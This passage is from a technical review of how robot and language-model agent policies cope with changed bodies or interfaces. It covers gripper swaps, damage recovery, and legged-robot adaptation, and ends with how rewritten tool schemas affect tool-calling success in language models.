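| Toy tiger into bowl, new gripper | 90% | 20% | 60% | 50% | 90% |
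| Toy tiger into bowl, new arm | 90% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| Open drawer, new gripper | 80% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Open drawer, new arm and gripper | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Toy tiger into bowl, wrist camera only, new gripper | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 70% |

In the drawer task, each repair alone barely helps, but together they restore most of the robot's skill, because either gap is enough to make it miss the handle. Testing one repair at a time can therefore make a useful repair look useless. As with the converted camera images of Heo and colleagues, the policy itself never changed, so it must have kept most of its skill through the swap.

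*Shadow* (Lepert, Doshi and Bohg, 2025) paints two black silhouettes into every image, one of the old robot and one of the new, with their grippers in the same position. It does this in both training and use, so the policy always receives images with the same combined shape. This avoids drawing a realistic robot, which can leave smears and false details in the image.

Without editing, policies scored close to 0% on every new robot in simulation. With the two silhouettes, their success rate matched the old robot's on five of six tasks. In real-robot tests, with 50 trials per method for each task and swap, Shadow succeeded on average more than twice as often as Mirage.

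One control test by Lepert and colleagues shows why Cloak has to distort its mask. They trained a policy on images in which the old robot was a plain black silhouette, with no second silhouette. The policy stacked blocks 94% of the time on the old robot, so it didn't need the robot's colours or surface details. On two new arms, also blacked out, it succeeded only 2% and 0% of the time because their outlines were unfamiliar.

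Shadow also provides the best evidence that these swaps are close to equivalent changes. Lepert and colleagues replayed the same demonstrations on each new robot in simulation and trained fresh policies on the results. The fresh policies succeeded 88% to 100% of the time on four tasks, compared with 95% to 97% on the original robot. When a policy scored near zero after the swap, almost all of the drop was therefore avoidable.

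Both methods need to know precisely where the camera is. Adding random errors of about 1 cm and 5° to the camera's recorded position cut Shadow's success at placing a mug from 98% to 64%, and at placing a hexagonal block from 76% to 16%. Shadow also needs a new policy for every new robot, and it can't transfer a skill from a gripper with jaws to a many-fingered hand. Piseno and colleagues tried a version of their method that borrows Shadow's idea and trains with the outline of the new hand. It reached 72% progress on the five-fingered hand, compared with 82% for training with random outlines, which doesn't require knowing the hand beforehand.

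### Matching surfaces, and tools held in the hand

Two fingertips are a crude description of a hand. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CEI*, match whole contact surfaces. They cover the finger pads of both robots with points, each with a position p and a direction n in which the surface faces. The mismatch between a point on one robot and a point on the other is

‖p − p′‖ − λ(n·n′),

which is small when the points are close together and face the same way (λ sets how much direction counts). The software pairs each point with its best match on the other robot, averages the mismatches, and adjusts the new hand's joints until the average stops falling.

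Wu and colleagues converted recordings from a Franka's two-jaw gripper to 16 combinations of four arms and four hands, and replayed the motions in simulation. Opening a drawer worked 78% to 100% of the time, picking up a cube 19% to 88%, and stacking cubes 0% to 57%. The choice of hand generally mattered more than the choice of arm. The researchers attribute the failures to slipping and other physical disturbances, which matter more in tasks that depend on a steady grip. A replayed motion can't react to a slip, so a policy that observes the scene might do better. In experiments on real robots, they trained new policies on the converted recordings, transferring three tasks from a gripper to a hand and three from the hand to the gripper. They report an average transfer ratio of 82.4% over ten trials per task.

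A tool held in the gripper adds another link between the arm and the object it works on. Chen and colleagues mention earlier work by Noguchi and colleagues that treats a grasped tool as part of the robot's body. Replacing a 20 cm spatula with a 25 cm one is then the same as lengthening the fingers, and the fingertip calculation moves the wrist back by 5 cm. But unlike a bolted-on gripper, a tool can sit at a different angle after every grasp, so the software would have to find its tip again each time. A substitute may also need a different motion, as when a cook has to turn food with a fork instead of a spatula. None of the experiments above tests a substituted tool, and their success with bolted-on grippers is only weak evidence that the same methods would work for one.

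### Training on many robots

A policy trained on many robots might also work on a new one, but early results were discouraging. *RT-1* (2022) reports that a policy trained only on a Kuka arm's recordings of picking objects out of bins scored 0% on a different robot. Mixing the Kuka recordings with the second robot's own raised that robot's bin-picking success from 22% to 39%, while success on its usual tasks fell only from 92% to 90%.

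*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) extended this to a much larger collection. Its model RT-2-X did about three times as well as its predecessor on skills that appeared in other robots' recordings but not in the test robot's own. This gain shows that one robot can pick up skills from another's recordings. In both cases, though, the robot that benefited had also supplied training data, so the results don't show what happens on a robot that supplied none.

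Salzer (2024), in *Bringing the RT-1-X Foundation Model for Robotic Control to New Embodiments*, tested RT-1-X, a related model from the same project, on the UMI-RTX, an old laboratory arm of a type absent from the training data (and unrelated to the UMI gripper). After more than 200 exploratory tests, Salzer ran 48 planned ones, in which the robot never picked anything up and its movements looked random.

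Salzer then fine-tuned the model on 100 demonstrations of picking up a banana, and it succeeded in 7 of 30 attempts. The same network trained only on those demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 30. That difference could be chance, but if misses of under 5 cm are counted as reaching the banana, the pretrained model reached it in 80% of attempts and the other in 33%. Pretraining evidently helped the model learn to use the new arm, even though it gave the model no usable skill before fine-tuning.

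The zero-shot failure may not be due to the arm alone, because the room, camera and table were also new. Even the fine-tuned model failed every time when a white cloth covered the black table. The model's movements may also not have been converted to the new arm's axes. Chen and colleagues point out that models of this family have no information about which axes a new robot uses. They fine-tuned Octo, a model pretrained on 800,000 recordings from many robots, on their Franka. It put the toy tiger in the bowl 70% of the time with the original gripper and 0% with the new one. Correcting the coordinates brought the success rate back to 70%. However, it was only 20% on the drawer task, and 10% on the tiger task with a different arm.

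Newer models still perform poorly on unfamiliar robot bodies. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) reports that pretrained VLAs tend to fail on them and need substantial extra training, and *AnyBody* (2025), a benchmark for unseen bodies, reports similar limits. *LAP* describes its model as the first VLA with substantial zero-shot transfer to unseen robots. The model expresses movements in ordinary language, so they are not tied to any one robot's joints. Piseno and colleagues object that its tests always used two-jaw grippers of the same colour, so the wrist camera's image hardly changed. Their own tests support this objection, since LAP-VLA lost about a fifth to a third of its progress on three new bodies.

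Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 1.5 in September 2025, after training it on two two-armed robots and a humanoid. The company reported that tasks demonstrated on only one of the three also worked on the others. That is a stronger result than *RT-1*'s, because the bodies differ more, but all three were in the training data. Of its successors, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents whole-body control, finer finger movements and teamwork, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents a model with better dexterity, reliability and safety. A more dexterous model won't necessarily work better with a gripper that wasn't in its training data. Testing that would require replacing the gripper and changing nothing else, as Piseno and colleagues did.

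### Does a similar body help?

*Neither Morphological Similarity nor Data Diversity Governs Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies* (2026), a July preprint, tested whether policies transfer more easily between similar robots, as engineers often assume. The experiments used 29 simulated robots, 14 of them arms and the rest walking machines. For each of the 812 ordered pairs, the researchers trained a network on the first robot, froze its middle layers, and trained new input and output layers on 30 demonstrations from the second robot. They compared the result with a network trained on those 30 demonstrations alone.

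The borrowed layers raised success by 0.8 percentage points on average, from 34.6% to 35.4%. Similarity, calculated from 13 features such as mass, reach and number of joints, did not predict which pairs gained (the correlation was 0.04).

Borrowing layers helped almost none of the arms, which limits what the result shows, because there was almost no benefit for similarity to predict. The experimenters did check that their method can detect a benefit, by borrowing layers from the same robot, but only on three arms and with five demonstrations instead of 30. In that setting, layers from a different arm also helped, by 5.4 points, compared with 12.1 for layers from the same arm. So 30 demonstrations may have been enough to make borrowing unnecessary. Each pair also had only one training run.

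Another experiment in the preprint trained a network on 28 robots and adapted it to the one left out. Arms scored 39 points higher on average than with training from scratch. The preprint attributes such gains to the amount of data. With the total held at 60 demonstrations, success was 51% when they all came from one robot and 49% when they were split among six. Many studies of robot variety lack this useful control, but the largest total it tested was 120 demonstrations, while DROID has about 75,000 recordings.

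The preprint also gives its networks new input and output layers for each robot, so its results don't measure a zero-shot swap. Its 13 features don't describe what a gripper looks like. When the policy stays frozen, resemblance does seem to matter. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the three-jaw gripper did worse than the two-jaw ones, and π0.5's performance dropped more with the five-fingered hand than with another two-jaw gripper.

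*Deleting Body Information from the Action Interface Causes Zero-Shot Transfer* (2026), another July preprint, tests whether policies transfer because they lack information about the body. The experimenters trained policies on five arms and tested them on five others. Policies that command only the end-effector, with no information about the arm behind it, transferred without further training. When the experimenters added information about the arm, transfer dropped sharply once the amount passed a threshold. The gap was 0.157 and appeared on all five test arms.

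Changing the information deliberately establishes a cause better than comparing finished systems, which differ in many respects at once. But the experiment used only five arms. If the information made no difference, all five would still show an effect in the same direction by chance one time in 16, which is more often than the usual threshold of one in 20. The scene also looked the same for every arm, so the experiment did not test the visual gap, where Cloak found most of the loss.

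An input about the body does harm when it takes values that were absent from training, and translating it into familiar values can work as well as removing it. Cloak deletes the gripper from the image but still gives its policy a full set of joint angles, translated into those of the old robot. Mirage deletes nothing and paints the old robot back into the image.

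## Robots whose bodies are damaged or built differently

The gripper repairs worked because an engineer had measured the new hand and could write the conversion in advance. When a robot breaks a leg, nobody has measured its changed body. Its controller can try stored alternatives, infer the body's properties from its recent movements, or rely on having trained with so many bodies that the new one resembles some of them. These methods differ widely in speed and in how much damage they can handle.

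### Searching a stored repertoire of gaits

Cully, Clune and colleagues described the best-known method for recovering from damage in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014). They gave a six-legged robot about 13,000 gaits before it was damaged. Each gait is a set of 36 numbers that determine how far and when each joint swings.

The team classified gaits by how much of the time each leg touches the ground, in five steps from never to always. With six legs, this gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Their software searched for the fastest gait for each combination by repeatedly copying a stored gait, altering the copy at random and simulating a walk. If the altered gait was the fastest so far for its combination, the software stored it. The search took 40 million simulated walks, or about two weeks on one computer, but engineers need to do it only once for each robot design. The resulting map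 includes gaits that hardly use one of the legs, which the robot needs if it loses that leg.

When the robot notices that it has slowed down, it tests a gait from the map and measures its speed with an onboard camera. It doesn't try to diagnose the damage. After one test, the predicted speed of every gait x becomes

P(x) + k(x, t)·(measured speed of t − P(t)),

where P is the speed in simulation, t is the gait it tested, and k is the similarity between the two gaits, from 1 for identical leg use to nearly 0 for very different use. (The full formula combines all the tests so far and allows for measurement error.)

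For example, suppose the map predicts 0.32 m/s for gait A, but the damaged robot manages only 0.08, which is 0.24 less. Gait B uses the legs in almost the same way (k = 0.9), so its prediction drops from 0.31 to 0.31 − 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.09. Gait C rests the broken leg and is quite unlike A (k = 0.1), so its prediction drops only from 0.28 to 0.26. The robot therefore tries C next, having ruled out gaits similar to A with a single test. The selection rule also favours gaits whose speed is still uncertain. The search stops when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the best remaining prediction.

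The table gives median speeds in metres per second. The standard gait is a common hand-designed one that moves three legs at a time.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

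In the four damaged conditions, the standard gait kept between 13% and 21% of its speed. The search found gaits with 53% to 75% of the speed it had reached on the undamaged robot. Some of the remaining loss was unavoidable, since losing a leg reduces what the robot can do. The search typically took 8 trials and 66 seconds, and 95% of runs took no more than 16 trials.

The stored map made the search this fast. When the experimenters ran a standard search of the same type directly on the 36 numbers, it found no working gait. They also tested the method on an eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. Across 14 kinds of damage, with joints stuck or bent out of line, the arm usually recovered in under 30 seconds and fewer than 10 trials.

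The method succeeds only if some stored behaviour still works on the damaged robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019), which reviews this approach and a follow-up called Reset-free Trial and Error, points out that this condition holds mainly for complex robots, such as humanoids and machines with many legs. A two-wheeled robot that loses a wheel, for example, has no alternative behaviour to find.

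### Inferring the body from half a second of movement

A six-legged robot can get through eight bad trials, but a four-legged robot may fall and damage itself further. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) described Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a controller that adapts in less than a second, without separate trials. They trained it entirely in simulation and then ran it on the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot.

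During training, the simulator supplies 17 numbers that describe the current conditions: the mass and position of the load (three numbers), the strength of each of the 12 motors, and the ground's friction and height. One network condenses these into eight numbers, called z, and the walking policy receives z along with its sensor readings. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so z comes to contain the information the policy needs to walk well.

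A real robot has no access to the 17 numbers, so a second network estimates z from the last half-second of sensor readings and commands. This network learns in the simulator, where its estimates can be compared with the correct z. The simulated robot walks using these estimates even when they are poor, so the network also learns from stumbles.

A controller can infer properties of a robot's body from its recent movement, because the same command has different effects on different bodies. Suppose a single motor of strength s moves a mass m, so that a command u produces an acceleration of s·u/m. If a command of 10 used to produce an acceleration of 5 and now produces 4, then s/m has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, and multiplying every command by 1.25 restores the old motion. The drop in s/m could come from a weaker motor or a heavier load, but in this example the correction is the same either way.

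For this reason, Kumar and colleagues estimate z, which describes how the robot should change its behaviour, and not the 17 physical quantities themselves. They compared several versions in simulation, with conditions that changed about once a second:

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| RMA with the estimating network switched off | 52.1% |
| Estimates the physical quantities | 56.5% |
| One policy trained on all conditions, with no estimate | 62.4% |
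| RMA | 73.5% |
| RMA given the true z | 76.2% |

The gain from 52.1% to 73.5% exaggerates the value of adapting, because the first policy had trained with an input that the experimenters then removed. The policy that never had an estimate is a fairer comparison, and RMA beat it by 11 points. RMA also came within three points of the bottom row, which is the upper limit for this design, so half a second of movement contained nearly all the information the policy needed. A method that adjusts z by trial and error reached only 41.7%, because the conditions changed faster than it could learn.

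Kumar and colleagues added weights to the real A1 robot's back, with five attempts per condition. It had trained with loads of up to 6 kg, but it could usually carry 12 kg, its own weight. With the estimating network switched off, it rarely fell but stopped moving forward when the load exceeded 8 kg. They also wrapped its feet in plastic and sent it across an oily sheet, which it crossed in 90% of attempts. In the run they analysed, the network's estimate changed when the feet began to slip and stayed changed as the robot kept walking across the oil.

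RMA's tests covered a much narrower range of bodily changes than the six-legged robot's. Motor strength varied by up to 10% either way in training, and between 88% and 122% of normal in the simulated tests. None of the 17 numbers represents a missing leg. RMA recovers about a hundred times faster than the search through stored gaits, but it has been shown to work only for changes similar to those its designers simulated.

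### A robot hand trained on widening variation

OpenAI's work on a robot hand includes an accidental example of a changed body. In an earlier project, the company trained a policy to turn a block in the hand to a series of target orientations, and it reached an average of 18.8 in a row before failing. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports that the same policy later averaged only 4.0. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in their equipment and simulation since then.

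They responded by training on a wider range of simulated hands. Earlier projects had varied properties such as friction, size and motor delay within manually chosen ranges. In the new method, *automatic domain randomization*, each range begins as a single value measured on the real robot. The software repeatedly sets one property to the edge of its range and tests the policy there. It widens the range slightly if the average score is above a threshold and narrows it if the score is below a lower one, so the training becomes more varied only as fast as the policy can handle.

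In ten trials each on the real robot hand, a policy trained on manually chosen ranges averaged 2.7 successes in a row, and one trained on widening ranges averaged 13.3. Both had trained for nearly 14 days. After much longer training, the second method averaged 32.0 out of a maximum of 50, also over ten trials. In simulation, the two policies with equal training scored almost the same (42.5 and 40.5), so a test in the familiar simulator would not have revealed the difference.

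The policy has a memory that carries information from one step to the next. The researchers hypothesise that if the training conditions vary too much to memorise, the network has to learn to identify the hand it is controlling while it moves. The scores on the real hand fit this hypothesis but don't establish it, because wide variation could also produce a policy that handles every hand in the same cautious way. Kumar and colleagues' comparison separates these explanations for their walking robot because it includes a policy trained on all the conditions with no way to identify them.

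The tests closest to damage came from the Rubik's cube task. In one test the researchers put a rubber glove on the robot hand, and in another they tied fingers together. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* reports that the hand could still make most of the moves, though less well than usual, and that training had included neither change. These tests were demonstrations, so they give no figures for how much performance fell or how long recovery took. Training the policy took roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

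### One policy for a thousand bodies

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) tests whether training a policy on more bodies makes it walk better in bodies it has never controlled. The researchers generated 1,012 simulated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 with four legs and 332 with six. They varied the number of knees in each leg from none to three, thigh and calf lengths from 0.4 to 1.6 times the standard, foot and torso size, and how far the knees could bend. They set aside a fifth of the robots for testing.

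These robots have different numbers of joints, so an ordinary network with one input per sensor and one output per motor can't control them all. Instead, the network receives a description of every joint, made up of 18 numbers. They include the joint's position on the body, the axis it turns around, its limits, the greatest force and speed of its motor, and the robot's total mass and size. For each joint j, the network combines this description dⱼ with the joint's current readings oⱼ (its angle, its speed and its last command) and adds up the results:

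z = w(d₁)·f(o₁) + w(d₂)·f(o₂) + … + w(dₙ)·f(oₙ).

The function f turns the readings into a list of features, and w uses the description to set how much each feature counts. The sum z has the same length whether the robot has 12 joints or 30. The network then computes a general plan of movement from z and from readings of the whole body, such as its tilt. A final part takes this plan and the description of one joint and produces that joint's command. It runs once for each joint, with the same weights each time.

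The walking policy receives descriptions in advance that identify each reading, whereas Tang and Ha's cart controller has to infer what each reading is.

Training had two stages. Reinforcement learning first produced a separate expert for each robot, which took about five days on 160 graphics processors. The shared network then learned to imitate the experts from about 2 billion recorded steps. (The text of the paper puts the number of training robots at 817, but its table gives 808, which also matches the number of recorded steps.)

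The researchers repeated the second stage with between 5% and 100% of the training robots. On the unseen robots, the average reward rose from 18 with about 40 training bodies to nearly 30 with all of them. For robots with four or six legs, performance levelled off at around 100 training bodies of the same type. For humanoids, which fall more easily, it was still rising at 278, the largest number tested. The reward combines a score for accurate walking with penalties for jerky or wasteful movement and has no fixed maximum, so it doesn't measure how close the shared policy came to an expert trained for each test robot.

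More bodies also meant more data, so the researchers ran a control with only 5% of the bodies and varied the amount of data from each. Adding data soon stopped improving performance, which is good evidence that the variety of bodies caused the gain. This seems to conflict with the July 2026 preprint on similarity between robots, which found no gain from spreading the same number of demonstrations over six robots. But that preprint trained new input and output layers for each robot. In the walking study, every new body is another example of how a joint's description relates to the right command, which is probably why the number of bodies mattered. The walking study also used hundreds of robots instead of six.

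The researchers then ran the policy on two real robots, with no further training. The four-legged Unitree Go2 walked steadily on grass, gravel and cobblestones. The humanoid Unitree H1 walked on a flat laboratory floor, but the transfer was less successful.

The researchers also restricted the Go2's right rear knee to 20% of its normal range. The robot held that leg farther back and walked with a stable limp. The paper gives no success rates for these tests, and there was no recovery time to measure, because the policy doesn't learn while it walks.

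Neither real robot was in the training set, but both were close to robots that were. The generator's standard dimensions were partly inspired by the Go2 and the H1, and in the training humanoid most similar to the H1, each joint was within a few centimetres of its position on the H1. Some training robots also had knees restricted to 20% of their range. The tests therefore show that the policy can handle new combinations of familiar variations. The generator didn't vary mass distribution or motor type, and all the simulated ground was flat.

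A policy like this also depends on a correct description of the body. Engineers can enter a stiff knee in the description, but when a knee seizes up unnoticed, the description is wrong and the policy can't correct it because it has no memory of past movement. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a policy that combines two older approaches, training on many generated bodies and inferring the body from movement. It can control unfamiliar robots with legs or wheels without precise knowledge of their build, because it receives a much longer record of its own movements than RMA does. The record can include earlier falls, and in extreme cases the robot walks better after falling a few times. The tests include motor failures and added weight.

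### Language models driving a humanoid

General-purpose language models have had little or no training in moving a body, but they can write programs, read instructions and take notes. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis on 25 November 2026, tests how well they can control a robot with these skills. It describes ten household and industrial tasks for a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

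For each task, a model had five practice episodes in different scenes. It could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes, each time starting afresh with a copy of those files. The three best models were:

| Model | Episodes completed, out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

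Results varied widely between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

How much of this skill comes from the language model depends on the level of its commands. At the lowest level, it would set every joint angle many times a second and keep the robot balanced. One level up, it tells a trained controller where to walk or put a hand, and the controller moves the joints. At the highest level, it chooses from a list of ready-made skills.

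*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the highest level of command. It let GPT Astra tidy an unfamiliar kitchen with a real G1 humanoid by calling ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. A different humanoid would need new skills, but the model's commands could stay the same, so most of the adaptation would happen outside the language model.

A trained controller probably handled balance and walking in Artificial Analysis's test, although Artificial Analysis describes the language models as "directly controlling a humanoid" through the kind of harness that coding agents use. In earlier tests, researchers at Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, and did much better when they supervised a trained controller. They concluded that the leading models of the time could not control a humanoid without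 one. It would also be surprising for every model to have a perfect walking record if each had to balance 29 joints by itself.

Robots can also fail when the model controlling them lacks information about the body. RoboColiseum, another simulated benchmark, tested language models with parts of their information removed. According to a Chinese press report from October 2026, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a model without a description of the gripper's shape and how it makes contact could try repeatedly without working out how to position the hand. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. Without a record of earlier steps, the system placed blocks in a box in two of four layouts instead of all four. In the failed attempts, it picked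 up the block but kept repeating the same unsuccessful placement.

In the Artificial Analysis test, the models had five episodes to practice with the G1 and write down what they learned. They may also have read about the G1 in training, since it is a commercial robot. Their weights stayed fixed, so anything they learned about the body during practice was stored in their notes and code. This is a form of relearning, but with far less practice than the billions of simulated steps used to train the walking policies.

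But the test doesn't measure adaptation to a changed body, because every model controlled the same undamaged G1 throughout practice and scoring. To measure that, a tester could lock one of the robot's elbows after the practice episodes without telling the model. The first scores after that would show how much of the code still worked, and another five practice episodes would show whether the model could find the fault and rewrite the code to work around it.

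## Language-model agents whose tools or screens are changed

Whether a language model is controlling a robot through code, booking a flight or editing a calendar, it writes text that a program turns into actions. Engineers can therefore rewrite much of its interface in minutes without changing the model or the task.

At the start of a task, the harness gives the model the tool schema and a description of each function. To call a function, the model writes its name and a value for each argument in a fixed format. The harness checks the call against the schema, runs the function, and adds the result or an error message to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another call or a final answer.

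### One action in three schemas

Liu and colleagues, who check each rewritten tool schema by decoding its calls back into the original actions, illustrate their method with a thermostat. Suppose a user wants the upstairs heating set to 21 degrees. In shorthand, three of their schemas require these calls:

| Schema | What the model has to write |
|---|---|
| Original | `set_thermostat(zone=upstairs, mode=heat, temperature=21)` |
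| All tools merged | `execute(operation=set_thermostat, set_thermostat::zone=upstairs, set_thermostat::mode=heat, set_thermostat::temperature=21)` |
| Transaction | `begin_set_thermostat()`, then one call each to write the zone, the mode and the temperature, then `commit_set_thermostat(txn_id=t1)` |

In the merged version, a single tool replaces all 13 heating tools and takes the choice of function as an argument. In the transaction version, the first call returns an identifier, t1, that every later call has to repeat, and the thermostat changes only on the last call. The decoder turns all three versions into the same action.

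The researchers used nine kinds of rewriting. Two change the number of tools, by merging them or splitting one into several (such as separate tools for heating and cooling). Four change how a tool looks, by renaming it, deleting its description, reordering its arguments or nesting them inside another object. The other three, which are the transaction, *reference resolution* and *schema discovery*, spread one action over several calls. In reference resolution, the model first exchanges a value such as "upstairs" for a code and then passes on the code. In schema discovery, it first has to ask which functions exist and what arguments they take.

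These rewrites produced 31 variants of the original schema. The test environment simulates 12 domains, such as calendars and car cabins, with 168 functions and 2,748 requests. Each request needs one to six actions and contains irrelevant remarks that the model must ignore. About 50,000 checks of the correct solutions found three programming errors before the tests began and none afterwards. A model succeeds only if it carries out exactly the right actions, but it can retry after the environment rejects an invalid call.

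### Which rewrites cause losses

Nine open-weight models were tested with all 32 schemas. Deleting descriptions, reordering arguments or nesting them changed each model's success rate by at most 4 points. Even replacing the tools' names with meaningless strings such as `fn_1748c5` lowered the success rate by at most 3 points, except for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, whose rate fell from 54% to 27%. A tool's name and description carry much of the same information, so most models can use the tool with only one of them.

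Merging all of a domain's tools into one lowered success rates by a median of 19 points, according to the paper's text (its detailed table implies 17). The effect varied widely between models. The table gives success rates for two versions of the merged tool.

| Model | Original tools | Merged, each argument labelled with its function | Merged, all arguments in one shared list |
|---|---|---|---|
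| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 36% | 32% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | 7% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | 75% | 43% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | 83% | 20% |

The change in the last column may not be purely equivalent. In Liu and colleagues' printed example, the shared list doesn't show which arguments belong to which function, so a model has to guess from their names or learn from error messages. Their check proves that the correct calls reach the same final state, but not that the schema gives the model the same information.

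Splitting tools did little harm, even when it produced about ten times as many tools. The damage from merging also depended on which functions shared a tool. With all 168 functions packed into 12 tools, Qwen3-4B succeeded 66% of the time when functions were grouped by domain and 23% when they were grouped randomly. Giving the groups meaningful names made almost no difference.

Transactions and schema discovery caused the largest losses in most of the older models. Qwen3-4B succeeded 28% of the time with transactions and 7% with schema discovery. The newer Qwen3.5 models scored between 75% and 84% on protocols like these.

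Two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, were tested with 13 of the schemas. Each scored 32 points lower with its worst schema than with its best. Both did worst with the schemas that show the functions of all 12 domains at once. Qwen3-4B also did worse with this larger catalogue, even when every tool kept its original name, so some of the 32-point gap may come from having more tools to choose from rather than from a new way of writing the same calls.

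The researchers also rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks. On one of them, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), merging tools cut Qwen3.5-27B's score from 73% to 6%, although the model had lost only one point in the simulated domains. Models could not retry after an invalid call in the benchmark runs, which may explain much of the difference.

### The right action in the wrong form

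Liu and colleagues sorted the failures into seven types. Four are visible: the model repeats itself until it runs out of turns, mishandles a transaction, calls something the schema doesn't contain and never recovers, or picks a function from the wrong group. The other three are silent: the model skips an action, performs an extra one, or supplies a wrong value. The same schema tended to cause the same kind of failure in different models. Merged tools led to invalid calls, and schema discovery led to wrong values.

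In many of the invalid calls, the model had chosen the right action. With merged tools, a model often called `set_thermostat` directly, although that name was now only a permitted value of an argument. To measure how often this happened, the researchers reran the test and carried out each invalid call as the original action it stood for. Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate with merged tools rose from 7% to 76%, compared with 77% with the original tools. Qwen3-4B's rose from 36% to 74%.

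Almost all of the loss for these two models therefore came from calls that had the right actions and values but were written in a form the harness didn't accept. Forcing the first call to follow the schema raised Qwen3-30B-A3B to 74%.

Gemma-4-12B made almost no errors of this kind but still scored zero, because it got stuck in a loop whenever it had to use a merged tool. Forcing a valid first call raised its score only to 50%.

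### Is a longer protocol a harder task?

A transaction preserves the outcome but needs more calls, so it could be harder simply because it is longer. The average request takes 2.8 original calls, each with 2.4 arguments. A transaction replaces each call with 1 + 2.4 + 1 = 4.4 calls, or about 12 per request. If every call had the same independent chance of going wrong, Qwen3-4B's success rate would fall from 77% to

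0.77^4.4 ≈ 32%,

which is close to the 28% it scored.

But other results don't fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-32B scored 77% with transactions and 76% without them, where the same formula predicts 30%. Reference resolution also adds calls, yet Qwen3-4B scored 77% with it, the same as with the original tools. Schema discovery can add as little as one call to a request, yet Qwen3-4B's score fell to 7% with it.

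Being able to follow a protocol once doesn't predict success either. Qwen3-4B followed the transaction protocol correctly on 97% of isolated instructions, but it seems to struggle to keep track of open transactions and the request at the same time.

The best evidence comes from training the model on each set of tools, which gives an estimate of the highest score it can reach with them. Qwen3-4B scored 77% with transactions after reinforcement learning on them alone, and 83% with the original tools after the same kind of training on those. The six-point gap is a rough estimate of how much harder transactions are for this model, which suggests that about 43 of the 49 points it had lost were avoidable.

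Dependence between calls can matter far more than their number. In a separate experiment on 160 tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced a single lookup with a chain of three, where each result feeds the next, and Qwen3-4B's success rate fell by 86 percentage points. Its success rate on the single lookup must have been at least 86%, and at that rate three independent lookups would all succeed more than 60% of the time.

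### Instructions, imitation and reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues compared several repairs on Qwen3-4B. The simplest was to add one sentence to the prompt explaining the schema's convention, for example that the model must open a transaction, reuse the returned identifier, and commit at the end. For the others, they trained the model on 2,000 requests, using either the original schema alone or a mixture of seven schemas. The mixture included every schema in the table except the one with reordered arguments.

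| Schema | Untrained | One sentence | Imitation, original schema | Imitation, mixture | Reinforcement learning, original schema | Reinforcement learning, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | – | 79% | 69% | 82% | 81% |
| Arguments reordered | 78% | 79% | 80% | 70% | 84% | 82% |
| All tools merged | 36% | 64% | 47% | 70% | 47% | 79% |
| Transaction | 28% | 34% | 18% | 51% | 30% | 62% |
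| Reference resolution | 77% | 80% | 64% | 73% | 83% | 88% |
| Schema discovery | 7% | 52% | 2% | 74% | 13% | 75% |

One sentence recovered much of the loss from merged tools and schema discovery but hardly helped with transactions. This fits the evidence that Qwen3-4B can follow the transaction protocol but stops following it during longer tasks.

More practice with the original tools didn't fix the difficult schemas. Supervised fine-tuning (imitation) on the mixture did, but it lowered scores on schemas that had been easy. The drop varied between training runs, with scores on the original schema ranging from 42% to 84%. It also depended on wording. The training requests followed templates, while the test requests were conversational. When the researchers rephrased 1,000 training examples in conversational language, average success over ten schemas in new domains rose from 57% to 71%.

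Reinforcement learning on the mixture fixed the failures on the hard schemas without this drawback. It worked best with no penalty for moving away from the original model. It also needed an environment that rejects invalid calls, because training doesn't teach a model to follow the schema if invalid calls still succeed.

A further experiment tested whether these gains extend to new schemas. The researchers fine-tuned the model on seven changes and tested it on others:

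| Test schemas | Change in success |
|---|---|
| The trained changes | +14.6 points |
| A stronger version of a trained change | +11.2 |
| New combinations of trained changes | +8.8 |
| New ways of regrouping and splitting tools | −2.4 |
| New class-level structures, including schema discovery | +1.2 |

The model probably learned separate conventions that it can combine. One new combination required exchanging a value for a code and then writing the code into a transaction, so a model that had practised both steps only had to do them in sequence. Schema discovery requires the model to request the list of functions before doing anything else, which it had never practised. The small gain in that row is informative because the untrained model scored 7%, which left plenty of room for improvement. The −2.4 is weaker evidence because some of those schemas were already easy.

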